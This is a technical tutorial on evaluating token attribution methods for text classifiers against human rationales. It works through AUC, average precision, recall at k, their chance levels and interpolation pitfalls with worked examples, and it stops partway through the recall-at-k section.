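# Scoring input attributions against human rationales with AUC, average precision and recall at k

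## Attributions, human rationales and the two questions asked about them

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or harmless for a social media post. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each label. An attribution is a list of scores, one per token, for how much each token contributed to one of those outputs. If the classifier labels a review negative and the attribution has its highest scores on "dull" and "lifeless", this indicates that those two words contributed most to the negative label.

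People can also give reasons for a label. Someone who finds the review negative can underline the words that led them to that judgment, and those words are a human rationale. Researchers score attributions by comparing them with such rationales, usually using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), average precision or recall at k. Readers may conclude from a good score that people would accept the attribution as a reason for the label, and that the model's output depended on the high-scoring tokens. The metrics measure something close to whether people would accept the attribution. Whether they also provide evidence about what the model depended on is a separate question, and most of the difficulty in interpreting the scores comes from it.

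### How attribution techniques produce scores

An attribution technique is a procedure that produces attributions. Most of the techniques below are used to explain transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then revises the vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, attention mixes the vectors, and attention weights set how much of each token's vector goes into the others. BERT-style classifiers, named after a widely used transformer from 2018, put an extra token in front of the text and predict the label from that token's final vector.

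The simplest technique uses attention weights as the attribution. It takes the top layer's weights from the extra token to all the others and averages them over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer. This takes very little computation. But by the top layer each vector already mixes material from many tokens, so a large weight on the position of "dull" may not be a large weight on the word itself. Attention rollout, a technique from 2020, tries to correct for this by averaging each layer's weight matrix with the identity matrix, then multiplying the resulting matrices together. The averaging allows for the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector past the attention step. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, point out that this averaging assumes the residual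 connection and the attention weights have equal influence.

Other techniques start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. Input times gradient multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the embedding, then reduces the products to one number per token by taking their norm or mean. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, compare this to multiplying each coefficient in a linear model by its feature value.

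Integrated gradients refines the idea. It starts from a baseline $b$ that stands for "no input", moves to the real input $x$ in $m$ small steps, and averages the gradient along the way. For component $k$ of token $j$'s embedding the score is

$$(x_{jk}-b_{jk})\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\left(b+\frac{c}{m}(x-b)\right)}{\partial x_{jk}}$$

where $f$ is the output to explain. It is not obvious what "no input" should mean for text. Ferrando and colleagues used the embedding of a mask token, with 100 steps. Fomicheva and colleagues used zeros for simplicity, and thought that a more informed choice could do better.

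LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes words at random to make many altered copies of the text, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a sparse linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words remain. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP also uses altered inputs. It scores a token by the change in output when that token joins a subset of the other tokens, taking a weighted average over the possible subsets or, in practice, over a sample of them.

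Decomposition techniques go the opposite way and take the model's internal vectors apart. ALTI, the technique that Ferrando and colleagues proposed, uses the fact that the output $y_i$ of a layer's attention block at position $i$ is, bias terms aside, a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each incoming token $j$. The closer a token's vector lies to the output, the larger its contribution:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

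ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices of all layers together, as rollout does with attention weights.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, objected that this reduces a whole vector to a single number at every layer and loses information each time. Their technique instead carries one vector per input token through every layer, including the feed-forward networks that ALTI leaves out, and through the final classification head. Feed-forward networks contain a non-linear step that does not split neatly among tokens, so DecompX replaces it with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output at the current input, and the parts still add up. Each token ends with its share of the logit, the raw score behind a label's probability. A negative share means that the token counted against the label.

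Attribution techniques often disagree. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) includes a tweet for which several techniques give different and sometimes contradictory attributions for the same transformer. Comparing attributions with human rationales is one way to choose among the techniques.

### What a human rationale looks like

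Annotators produce a human rationale by marking the tokens that justify the label. Datasets store it as a 1 for each marked token (a rationale token) and a 0 for every other token. Atanasova and colleagues give an example from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the first sentence, an adult dressed in black holds a stick. In the second, an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the rationale consists of "holds a stick" in the first sentence and "empty-handed" in the second. The table below shows the rationale for the first sentence, with invented attribution scores in the bottom row for use later.

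| Token | An | adult | dressed | in | black | holds | a | stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution (invented) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The article "a" is a rationale token, although on its own it has nothing to do with the label. An attribution that gives it a low score will agree slightly less with the human rationale, whether or not that is reasonable.

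The rationale share, the fraction of a text's tokens that people marked as rationale, varies a great deal between datasets. In the test sets that Atanasova and colleagues used, the average e-SNLI pair had 5.3 rationale tokens out of 27.4 (roughly 19%), the average tweet in a sentiment dataset had 10 out of 20.5 (roughly 49%), and the average film review had 56 out of 835 (roughly 7%). On some metrics, even a random ranking scores higher when the rationale share is higher.

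A rationale can come from someone who wasn't asked to explain anything. Fomicheva and colleagues took machine translations that professional translators had corrected and treated the corrected words as the rationale for a low quality score.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For an attribution, this means how well it agrees with human rationales, which serve as the record of what people accept as the reason. Faithfulness is how accurately the attribution reflects what the model's output depended on, and its definition doesn't involve human rationales. Tests of faithfulness change the input and measure the effect on the output. Two such measures are comprehensiveness, which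 is how far the model's confidence falls when the top-scored tokens are removed, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls when only those tokens are kept.

It is easy to build an attribution that is plausible but not faithful. For example, a technique could ignore the classifier and look each word up in a list of praise and complaint, so that "superb" gets 1 and "the" gets 0. On film reviews, its attributions would probably agree quite well with what people mark, but they would be the same for a classifier that relied on the length of the review or one with random weights. An attribution can also be faithful but not plausible. If a classifier relies on exclamation marks, a faithful attribution has to rank them highest, and it will then score badly against any sensible human rationale.

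Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting.

### Why the metrics work on rankings

F1 measures how well two sets of tokens match. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of selected tokens that are rationale tokens) and recall (the fraction of rationale tokens that are selected). An attribution gives each token a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold for selecting tokens before computing F1.

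The invented scores above show how much F1 depends on the threshold, even when the attribution stays the same. A threshold of 0.22 selects "holds" and "stick", and F1 is 0.80. Lowering it to 0.15 adds "black", and F1 drops to 0.67. At 0.05 it selects five tokens and F1 is 0.50, and at 0.30 it selects none, so F1 is zero.

Using one threshold for all texts and attribution methods would not help much either, because their scores have different ranges. Attention weights sum to one over a text, so they shrink as texts get longer. Gradient norms have no upper limit, and DecompX gives negative scores. Fomicheva and colleagues set aside F1 and the similar Matthews correlation coefficient because both need binary predictions. They also computed their metrics for each text and then averaged them, since scores from different texts are not necessarily comparable.

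Ranking metrics avoid the problem by using only the order of the tokens when sorted by score. AUC is the probability that a random rationale token scores higher than a random non-rationale token, with ties counting as half. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a rationale token appears. Neither changes if every score doubles. Recall at k is the fraction of all rationale tokens that appear among the k highest-scored tokens. It does need a cut-off, but the cut-off is a number of tokens, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

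Ranking metrics don't measure how far apart the scores are, which a reader could see on a heat map. In the example, "black" ranks third whether its score is 0.24, almost level with "holds", or 0.13, about half as much.

### How the metrics came into use

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gave the practice its standard form. It put seven datasets with human rationales into a common format and proposed metrics for them. For models that select tokens outright, it used F1 on single tokens and on spans, where a predicted span counts as a hit if its overlap with a human span, divided by their union, exceeds one half. For models that score tokens, it used the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. Plausibility and faithfulness already diverged in its baseline results. Among attention, gradients and LIME, attention had the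 largest area on five of the seven datasets but the lowest comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, on all seven.

Atanasova and colleagues followed with mean average precision, which is the average precision for each text, averaged over the dataset. This differs little from the area under the precision-recall curve, since average precision sums that area in steps, and Fomicheva and colleagues use both names for what is evidently the same column of results. Atanasova and colleagues' new contribution was the breadth of their comparison, which covered several families of techniques, three tasks and three model architectures, and tested agreement with human rationales as one of five properties. They called agreement a simple way to approximate the quality of an attribution, but granted that it does not necessarily mean the scores explain the model's predictions. In their results, high agreement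 and high faithfulness did not reliably occur together.

Fomicheva and colleagues then reported AUC, average precision and recall at k for quality estimation, the task of predicting how good a machine translation is without a reference translation. They added average precision because AUC can be misleadingly high when one class of token is much rarer than the other. They also reported the proportion of sentences in which the highest-scored word was an error. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, used the same three metrics for sentiment classifiers trained to agree with human rationales. They asked whether such training changes only the attributions it acts on or also those from other techniques, so their conclusions depend more on the metrics than those of a plain comparison of techniques do.

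Scores of this kind are still used in 2026, especially in hate speech research. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate plausibility metrics that need a yes or no for each token, such as F1, from those that accept continuous scores. For continuous scores, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, on one English and one Portuguese dataset. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) use the same area as their main metric for integrated gradients and SHAP on HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, because rationale tokens are sparse. Their second metric is an overlap score with a threshold at each text's median attribution score, which selects at least half of the tokens in every post, however few the annotators marked.

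The metrics have stayed in use through several generations of language models, but the classifiers under test have changed less than the language models have. Both of these 2026 studies use BERT and closely related models, and Muscato and colleagues say they chose such models to stay comparable with earlier work.

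## AUC and average precision

The calculations below use one invented example, the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful", which is labeled positive. The human rationale is "acting", "truly" and "wonderful", leaving seven other tokens. The table lists the tokens from highest to lowest invented attribution score. For each token, the last three columns give recall, the false positive rate (the fraction of the seven other tokens selected) and precision at the threshold that selects that token and everything above it.

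| Rank | Token | Score | Human rationale | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wonderful | 0.90 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | thin | 0.60 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | but | 0.45 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 4 | truly | 0.40 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | plot | 0.30 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 6 | acting | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 7 | is (second) | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
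| 8 | the (second) | 0.08 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 9 | is (first) | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | The (first) | 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The high rank of "thin" may be faithful, since the word is the strongest evidence against a positive label and a classifier's output could well depend on it. But someone explaining why the sentence is positive would not underline "thin", so every metric in this section penalizes its high rank.

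### From the ROC curve to a count of pairs

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. It starts at the bottom left, where no tokens are selected. Each rationale token moves the curve up by 1/3, and each other token moves it right by 1/7. In the example, the curve goes up for "wonderful", right twice for "thin" and "but", up for "truly", right for "plot", up for "acting", and right four times to the top right corner.

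AUC is the area under this curve. The steps divide the plot into a grid of 3 × 7 = 21 cells, and each cell stands for one pair made of a rationale token and an other token. A cell lies under the curve exactly when the rationale token of that pair has the higher score. So the area is the fraction of pairs in the right order. "Wonderful" outranks all seven other tokens, "truly" outranks five and "acting" outranks four, which makes 16 pairs out of 21 and an AUC of 0.76. (A tie would cut its cell in half diagonally, which is why ties count half.)

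In the five wrongly ordered pairs, "thin" and "but" rank above "truly", and "thin", "but" and "plot" rank above "acting". AUC depends only on the number of these errors, not on where they occur in the ranking.

### Average precision

Average precision (AP) uses the precision column instead. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, the documentation page for a function in a widely used Python library, defines it as

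$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_n\left(\text{recall}_n-\text{recall}_{n-1}\right)\cdot\text{precision}_n$$

where $n$ runs over the thresholds. Recall only rises at a rationale token, so all the other terms are zero. In the example it rises by 1/3 at ranks 1, 4 and 6, where precision is 1, 2/4 and 3/6:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{2}{4}+\frac{3}{6}\right)=0.67$$

AP and AUC are easier to compare when both start from 1 and subtract a penalty for each rationale token. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the text and $R$ the number of rationale tokens. For the $i$-th rationale token from the top, let $r_i$ be its rank and $b_i$ the number of other tokens above it. If no scores tie, then

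$$\mathrm{AUC}=1-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{b_i}{N-R}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{AP}=1-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{b_i}{r_i}$$

The numerators are the same. For AUC, the denominator is the number of other tokens in the whole text. For AP it is the rank of the rationale token, which is small near the top of the list, so an error there costs more. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general version of this for any classifier with continuous scores. (AUROC is their name for AUC, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.)

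Three swaps of neighbouring words in the example each change AUC by 1/21, but swaps nearer the top of the ranking change AP more. Moving "truly" above "but" raises AUC from 0.76 to 0.81 and AP from 0.67 to 0.72. Moving "acting" above "plot" instead also raises AUC to 0.81, but raises AP only to 0.70. Swapping "wonderful" and "thin" at the top instead lowers AUC to 0.71 and AP to 0.50.

The two metrics can also rank two attributions in opposite orders. Suppose a second attribution ranks "thin" first and then all three rationale tokens. It has only three pairs in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.86, well above the first attribution's 0.76. But its AP is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.64, slightly below 0.67. Someone who wants the rationale tokens near the top as a group would prefer the second attribution, while someone who will only look at the highest-scored token would prefer the first.

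### Joining the points with straight lines

AP is an area made of rectangles: each rise in recall gets the precision reached at the end of that rise. Another way to get an area from the same points is to join them with straight lines and add up the trapezoids. The usual starting point is recall 0 and precision 1. In the example, the first third of the recall axis contributes 1/3, since precision is 1 throughout. On the second third, precision climbs from 1/3 (after "but") to 1/2 (at "truly"), with an average of 5/12. On the last third it climbs from 2/5 to 1/2, with an average of 9/20. The total is

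$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{5}{12}+\frac{9}{20}\right)=0.62$$

compared with 0.67 for AP. Papers often use the two names interchangeably, so a difference of 0.05 can come from the software alone.

The trapezoidal version is the lower of the two here, although the documentation warns that it "can be too optimistic". This is because the scores in the example are all different, so tokens join the selection one at a time. Recall rises when a rationale token joins, and adding a correct token can't lower precision. Each straight line therefore starts at or below the height of the rectangle it replaces. As long as the curve keeps all its points, the trapezoidal area is never larger than AP.

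The optimism appears when many tokens share a score. An attribution that gives all ten tokens the same score has only one threshold, with recall 1 and precision 0.30, so its AP is 0.30. The area under a straight line from the starting point to that single point is 0.65, more than the 0.62 of the attribution in the table, even though a constant score contains no information. A less extreme attribution, with a positive score for "wonderful" and zero for everything else, has an AP of 0.53 and a trapezoidal area of 0.77. Among common techniques, LIME is likely to have its area inflated this way, because a sparse linear model can leave many tokens at exactly zero.

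Dingwall identified the same problem in *Stepping away from linear interpolation*. When negative examples outnumber positive ones, linear interpolation systematically favors models that give few distinct scores. In this undated notebook, he describes linear interpolation as scikit-learn's method at the time and proposes steps instead. According to the current documentation, the function does not interpolate. A figure computed with an old version of the library may therefore be a trapezoidal area even if the paper calls it average precision.

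The problem affects more than one library. A blog post, *The scikit-learn AUPRC implementation is wrong (or at least overly optimistic), apparently*, quotes a preprint by Chen and colleagues, who tested ten popular tools used in more than 3,000 published studies. The tools did not all rank classifiers in the same order, and some gave values that were too high.

DeYoung and colleagues' definition for ERASER fits both versions, so only the evaluation code can show which one a given score uses. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) use the version with steps in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They compute AP for each text as a mean of precisions weighted by the change in recall, then average it over the dataset. It is safest to compare only scores from the same implementation, particularly if one of the attribution methods produces many ties.

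### What happens in longer texts

Suppose the example sentence opens a longer review, and the next 90 tokens are about the reviewer's journey to the cinema. None of these tokens are marked as rationale, and all of them have lower attribution scores than the first ten. Five pairs are still in the wrong order, but there are now 3 × 97 = 291 pairs in total, so AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.98. AP stays at 0.67 because the rationale tokens are still at ranks 1, 4 and 6.

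The AUC of 0.98 reflects the fact that the attribution ranked the 90 added irrelevant tokens below the rationale tokens, which the raw AP value does not capture. This AUC can still seem too high, because the ranking of the original ten tokens hasn't changed and half of the first six tokens are still wrong.

A text can also get longer by gaining tokens throughout the ranking, not just at the bottom. If each of the seven other tokens becomes ten tokens with about the same score, 20 tokens separate "wonderful" from "truly" and 10 separate "truly" from "acting". The fraction of pairs in the right order doesn't change, so AUC stays at 0.76. But the rationale tokens are now at ranks 1, 22 and 33, and AP falls to 0.39. A longer text can therefore raise AUC without changing AP, or lower AP without changing AUC, depending on where the additional tokens rank.

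Real reviews look more like the second case. Ferreira and colleagues scored the top-layer attention of a sentiment classifier, trained without human rationales, on the Movies dataset of film reviews, which averaged 786 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 100, AUC was 70.0 and AP was 27.7. An AUC of 70.0 means that, on average, 30% of the non-rationale tokens outrank a given rationale token. In a 786-token review, that is around 200 tokens, enough to keep precision low at most of the ranks where rationale tokens appear.

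Comparing AP across datasets doesn't show which attributions better separate rationale tokens from other tokens unless one knows what a random ranking would score on each dataset. On SST, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews with about 25 tokens each, input times gradient had an AP of 50.7 for the same kind of classifier, nearly twice attention's 27.7 on Movies. But its AUC on SST was also 50.7, about what a random ranking would get, so it could barely tell rationale tokens from other tokens. Attention on Movies had a fair ability to do so, despite its lower AP.

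### Chance levels

In a random ranking, each rationale token is equally likely to be above or below each non-rationale token, so the expected AUC is 0.5 for any text.

Chance AP is only approximately equal to the rationale share, as Bestgen (2015) showed in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*. People often assume the two are equal because a random ranking spreads the rationale tokens evenly, so precision should stay at the rationale share all the way down the ranking. Bestgen took five documents, two of them relevant, and wrote out all ten possible rankings. Their mean AP is 0.593, well above the 0.40 that the usual assumption gives.

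AP averages precision only over the ranks where a rationale token appears, so each selection it uses contains at least one correct token. This has the largest effect near the top of the ranking. At rank 1, precision is either 0 or 1, and AP includes it only when it is 1.

The exact value follows in three steps. First, the token at rank $i$ is a rationale token with probability $R/N$. Second, if it is one, then $R-1$ of the remaining $N-1$ tokens are rationale tokens, and the $i-1$ ranks above contain $(i-1)(R-1)/(N-1)$ of them on average. Adding the token itself and dividing by $i$ gives the expected precision at that rank. Third, multiplying by $R/N$, summing over all ranks and dividing by $R$ gives

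$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{AP}]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i}\left[1+(i-1)\frac{R-1}{N-1}\right]=\frac{1}{N}\left[H_N+\frac{(R-1)(N-H_N)}{N-1}\right]$$

where $H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a more general formula for recommendation lists that stop after $k$ items, and setting $k=N$ turns it into this one. With $N=5$ and $R=2$ it reproduces Bestgen's 0.593.

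For the example sentence, $H_{10}=2.93$ and the chance level is 0.45, which is 1.5 times the rationale share of 0.30. The next table applies the formula to that sentence, to the padded version, and to texts with roughly the average lengths and rationale lengths that Atanasova and colleagues reported for their test sets. The last three rows are approximate because a dataset's true chance level is the average of the chance levels of its individual texts.

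| Text | Tokens | Rationale tokens | Rationale share | Chance level of AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example sentence | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Example with 90 tokens added | 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| e-SNLI sentence pair | 27 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Tweet | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Film review | 835 | 56 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The rationale share approximates the chance level well in long texts, and Bestgen found a difference between the two of less than 0.01 once a collection has 600 items. In short texts the share is below the chance level, so attributions compared with it look better than they should.

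Padding the sentence leaves its AP at 0.67 but lowers the chance level, the AP expected from a random ranking, from 0.45 to 0.07. One way to account for this is to subtract the chance level from AP and divide by 1 minus the chance level. This gives 0.39 for the short sentence and 0.64 for the padded one, so the adjusted AP also rises when the 90 tokens are added. The chance level also depends on the joining rule, so a trapezoidal area needs its own baseline. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives the expected area for a random ranking separately for different interpolation methods.

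Fomicheva and colleagues included a random baseline in their study of machine translation, where the rationale tokens are the wrongly translated words. For translations from Nepali, about two thirds of the words were errors, and the random baseline had an AP of 0.75. For translations from Romanian, where errors were much rarer, the best attribution technique was attention, with an AP of 0.73. Judged by AP alone, random scores on Nepali look better than attention on Romanian, but the AUC was 0.52 for the random scores and 0.79 for attention.

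Their random baseline has an AUC slightly above 0.5 in all three languages, reaching 0.56 in Estonian. This may be because they gave each word the highest score among its pieces, whereas the chance level of 0.5 assumes one random draw per word. Words that the model splits into several pieces get several draws, which would raise the AUC if such words are more often errors.

Zaman and Belinkov compared attribution techniques on e-SNLI and reported AP values from 0.230 to 0.655, but the table with those values has no random baseline. Chance is near 0.28 in the e-SNLI row, so their lowest value is worse than random, and LIME's, at about 0.40, is less impressive than it seems. The best techniques, at about 0.65, are still far above chance.

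Attention's AP of 27.7 on Movies may have been only about one and a half times chance, rather than the nearly four times suggested by the chance level of 0.07 in the film review row. In the same results from Ferreira and colleagues, attention rollout had an AUC of 49.6 on Movies, almost exactly chance, and an AP of 18.5. Other rankings in their table with an AUC near 50 also had an AP of about 18. If these rankings were close to random, the chance level for AP in this version of the dataset was about 0.18, and people had marked roughly one token in six. This is plausible, since DeYoung and colleagues had collected more complete rationales for part of the film reviews. The estimate is rough because a ranking with rationale tokens bunched at both ends can also have an AUC near 50 without being random.

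Chance levels are averages, and a random ranking of a single short text can score far from them. The example's three rationale tokens can occupy 120 different sets of ranks, and 16 of these give an AUC of at least 0.76, so a random ranking does as well as the example's attribution 13% of the time. The proportion is the same for AP, though the 16 sets are not the same ones. The standard deviation of AUC for a random ranking of this sentence is 0.21. For the mean of 100 similar sentences with independent rankings, it is 0.02, so a mean of 0.76 would be very unlikely by chance. Manzhos and colleagues derive the variance of AP for the same purpose.

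### When AUC is below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that rationale tokens tend to rank below other tokens. A random ranking would stay near 0.5 over a large enough set of texts, so a score well below that means the ranking is informative but reversed.

The clearest example in the results of Ferreira and colleagues is attention rollout on SST, with an AUC of 27.9 for the classifier trained without rationales. Reversing a ranking swaps the correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs, so the new AUC is 100 minus the old one. Reversed, rollout would have an AUC of 72.1 on SST, higher than any of the six techniques they tested on that classifier. The best of those was ALTI, with 59.0.

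A low AUC isn't enough reason to reverse rollout's scores, because people would need human rationales to know that the reversal helps. The effect would also vary by dataset, since rollout had an AUC of 49.6 on Movies, where reversing the scores would barely change it, and 37.1 on a set of 50 business reviews. The sign of the scores can't explain the low AUC, as it can with other techniques, because rollout multiplies matrices without negative entries. Rollout may instead give its highest scores to tokens such as articles and punctuation, which annotators rarely mark. In a short sentence with a high rationale share, that would be enough to push the rationale tokens down the ranking.

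AP has no such symmetry. If the example's ranking is reversed, the rationale tokens move to ranks 5, 7 and 10, and AP is (1/5 + 2/7 + 3/10)/3 = 0.26. This value can't be calculated from the original AP of 0.67 without knowing the ranks. AP also can't get near zero in a short text. With three rationale tokens out of ten, the worst ranking still has an AP of 0.22. A value of 0.30 may therefore look like weak but positive agreement when it is well below the chance level of 0.45. AUC makes a reversed ranking much easier to notice.

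### Is average precision better when rationale tokens are rare?

Many researchers, including Fomicheva and colleagues and Ferreira and colleagues, believe that precision-recall measures are better than AUC when one class is much rarer than the other. The padded sentence illustrates the standard argument. Three false positives are only 3% of the 97 other tokens, so the ROC curve hardly moves to the right and AUC is 0.98. Precision compares the same three false positives with the three rationale tokens, so it is only 0.50 when all the rationale tokens have been found. Someone looking at the words highlighted at that point would see that half of them are outside the rationale.

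McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim. In a review of more than 1.5 million papers, partly automated with a language model, they found that authors often make the claim without a citation or cite papers that don't argue for it. Their mathematical objection is the difference in denominators described earlier. When the data are fixed, the two measures differ in how much they penalise errors at different points in the ranking. Swapping two adjacent items that are in the wrong order always raises AUC by the same amount, but it raises AP more near the top. Whether that is desirable depends on how serious different errors are, and the rarity of a class isn't enough to decide it.

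Their theorem states that the fix at the higher score always gains more, but this has exceptions for AP on a finite list. Moving the $i$-th rationale token up one place from rank $r$, past a non-rationale token, adds $i/(R\,r(r-1))$ to AP. This gain shrinks with $r$ but grows with $i$. If a text has two rationale tokens, at ranks 10 and 12, moving the first up one place raises AP from 0.133 to 0.139, while moving the second raises it to 0.141. AP still gives much more weight to the top when rationale tokens are already near it, as in the example sentence.

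McDermott and colleagues also argue that AUPRC can be unfair when positive cases are more common in one group of people than in another, because the corrections that raise AUPRC most tend to be in the group with the higher rate. They simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever correction improved the chosen metric most. Optimizing AUPRC mainly helped the higher-rate group. In a more realistic variant, which chose among random reshufflings of the scores, it even lowered AUC for the lower-rate group. Optimizing AUC improved both groups together. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker. The pattern appeared where the groups' rates were far apart, but the results were mixed where they were close.

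The fairness argument depends on putting all cases into a single ranking, where the two groups compete for the top places. It therefore doesn't apply to attributions when each text is scored separately, but it would apply to a pooled ranking of all tokens in a corpus. Averaging over texts works in the other direction, making mean AP most sensitive to texts with very few rationale tokens. If the only rationale token in a text moves from rank 2 to rank 1, the text's AP rises by 0.5. In a film review with 56 rationale tokens, moving the highest-ranked one from rank 2 to rank 1 adds less than 0.01.

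AUC also weights errors equally only within a text. One swap changes the AUC by 1/21 in the example sentence and by 1/43,624 in a review with 56 rationale tokens out of 835. When the scores are averaged across texts, one swap in the short sentence counts as much as about 2,000 swaps in the review.

The argument about costs carries over. All techniques in a comparison face the same texts with the same rationale shares, so the rarity of rationale tokens can't by itself favour one technique over another. The usual case for AP is weak in short texts. The tweet in the table of chance levels is not imbalanced, and the e-SNLI pair is only mildly so. For texts like these, the choice should depend on what the attribution is for. AP fits better if a reader will only look at a few highlighted words. AUC fits better if the aim is to compare techniques without a particular use in mind, or if it matters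 that the last rationale token doesn't rank among articles and prepositions. The worry about AUC is more serious for film reviews with hundreds of tokens, because a ranking can have a high AUC while most of the tokens a reader would look at are wrong. But it would not apply to a use that depends on the entire ranking.

In Fomicheva and colleagues' results for translations from Estonian, the choice between AUC and AP changes how attention compares with integrated gradients. On AUC, the two methods were almost level, with 0.65 for attention and 0.66 for integrated gradients, and both were above the random baseline's 0.56. On AP, integrated gradients had 0.63, but attention had 0.57, barely above the random baseline's 0.56. Attention ranked errors above correct words more often than chance would, but it often put a correct word first, and AP penalizes mistakes in that position most. The highest-scored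 word was an error in only 52% of sentences for attention, compared with 65% for the random baseline and 72% for integrated gradients.

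## Recall at k and other scores with a cut-off

AUC and average precision depend on the whole ranking, including the order of tokens far down the list that no reader would look at. The alternative is to compare only the $k$ highest-scored tokens with the human rationale. In the sentence about the thin plot and the wonderful acting, the top three tokens are "wonderful", "thin" and "but". Only "wonderful" is in the rationale, so recall at 3 is 1/3. The next two tokens are "truly" and "plot", so recall at 5 is 2/3. The sixth is "acting", so recall at 6 is 1.

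Recall at $k$ never falls as $k$ grows, so a value means little without knowing how the researchers chose $k$. Two different metrics are called "recall at $k$".

### One k per text or one k for all

Fomicheva and colleagues set $k$ for each text to $R$, the number of rationale tokens in that text. If $h$ of the top $k$ tokens are rationale tokens, recall is $h/R$ and precision is $h/k$. Because $k=R$, recall, precision and F1 are equal. The example has three rationale tokens, and one of them is in the top three, so all three scores are 0.33. In information retrieval, where the metric comes from, this version is usually called R-precision. A 2022 shared task on translation quality made recall at k its main metric.

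The other metric uses the same $k$ for every text. Since $h$ can't exceed $k$, recall can't exceed $k/R$ when $k$ is smaller than $R$. A film review with 56 rationale tokens has a recall at 5 of only 0.09 even if all five selected tokens are correct. The maximum score is therefore lower when annotators mark whole sentences than when they mark single words, regardless of the attribution.

Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work by Fomicheva for their recall at k, but define it only as recall "for a specific number of tokens k" without giving the number. Their results suggest that they used $k=R$. For some of their rankings with an AUC near chance, recall at k was 42.7 on SST, 26.3 on the 50 business reviews and 16.6 on Movies. A random ranking puts a fraction $k/N$ of the rationale tokens in the top $k$, where $N$ is the length of the text. The texts average 25, 84 and 786 tokens, so $k$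 would have to be about 11, 22 and 130 to match these scores, which rules out a single fixed number. The value of $k$ also can't be a fixed percentage of each text, because recall would then be about the same on all three datasets.

If $k=R$, these recall values should be close to the rationale shares. The formula for chance-level average precision provides an indirect check. With those shares and lengths, it gives 49, 30 and 17, which are close to the same rankings' average precisions of 50.7, 31.1 and 18.5.

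Their formula can also lead to an off-by-one error. It counts rationale tokens whose rank is less than $k$, which covers the top $k$ only if ranks start at 0, as positions do in Python. If ranks start at 1, it covers only the top $k - 1$, and recall at 4 in the example would be 1/3 instead of 2/3.

### Chance levels, ceilings and floors

The chance level is simpler than for average precision. In a random ranking, each of the $R$ rationale tokens has a probability of $k/N$ of landing in the top $k$, so the expected number of hits is $Rk/N$. Dividing by $R$ gives the expected recall, and dividing by $k$ gives the expected precision:

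$$\mathrm{E}[\text{recall at }k]=\frac{k}{N}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{E}[\text{precision at }k]=\frac{R}{N}$$

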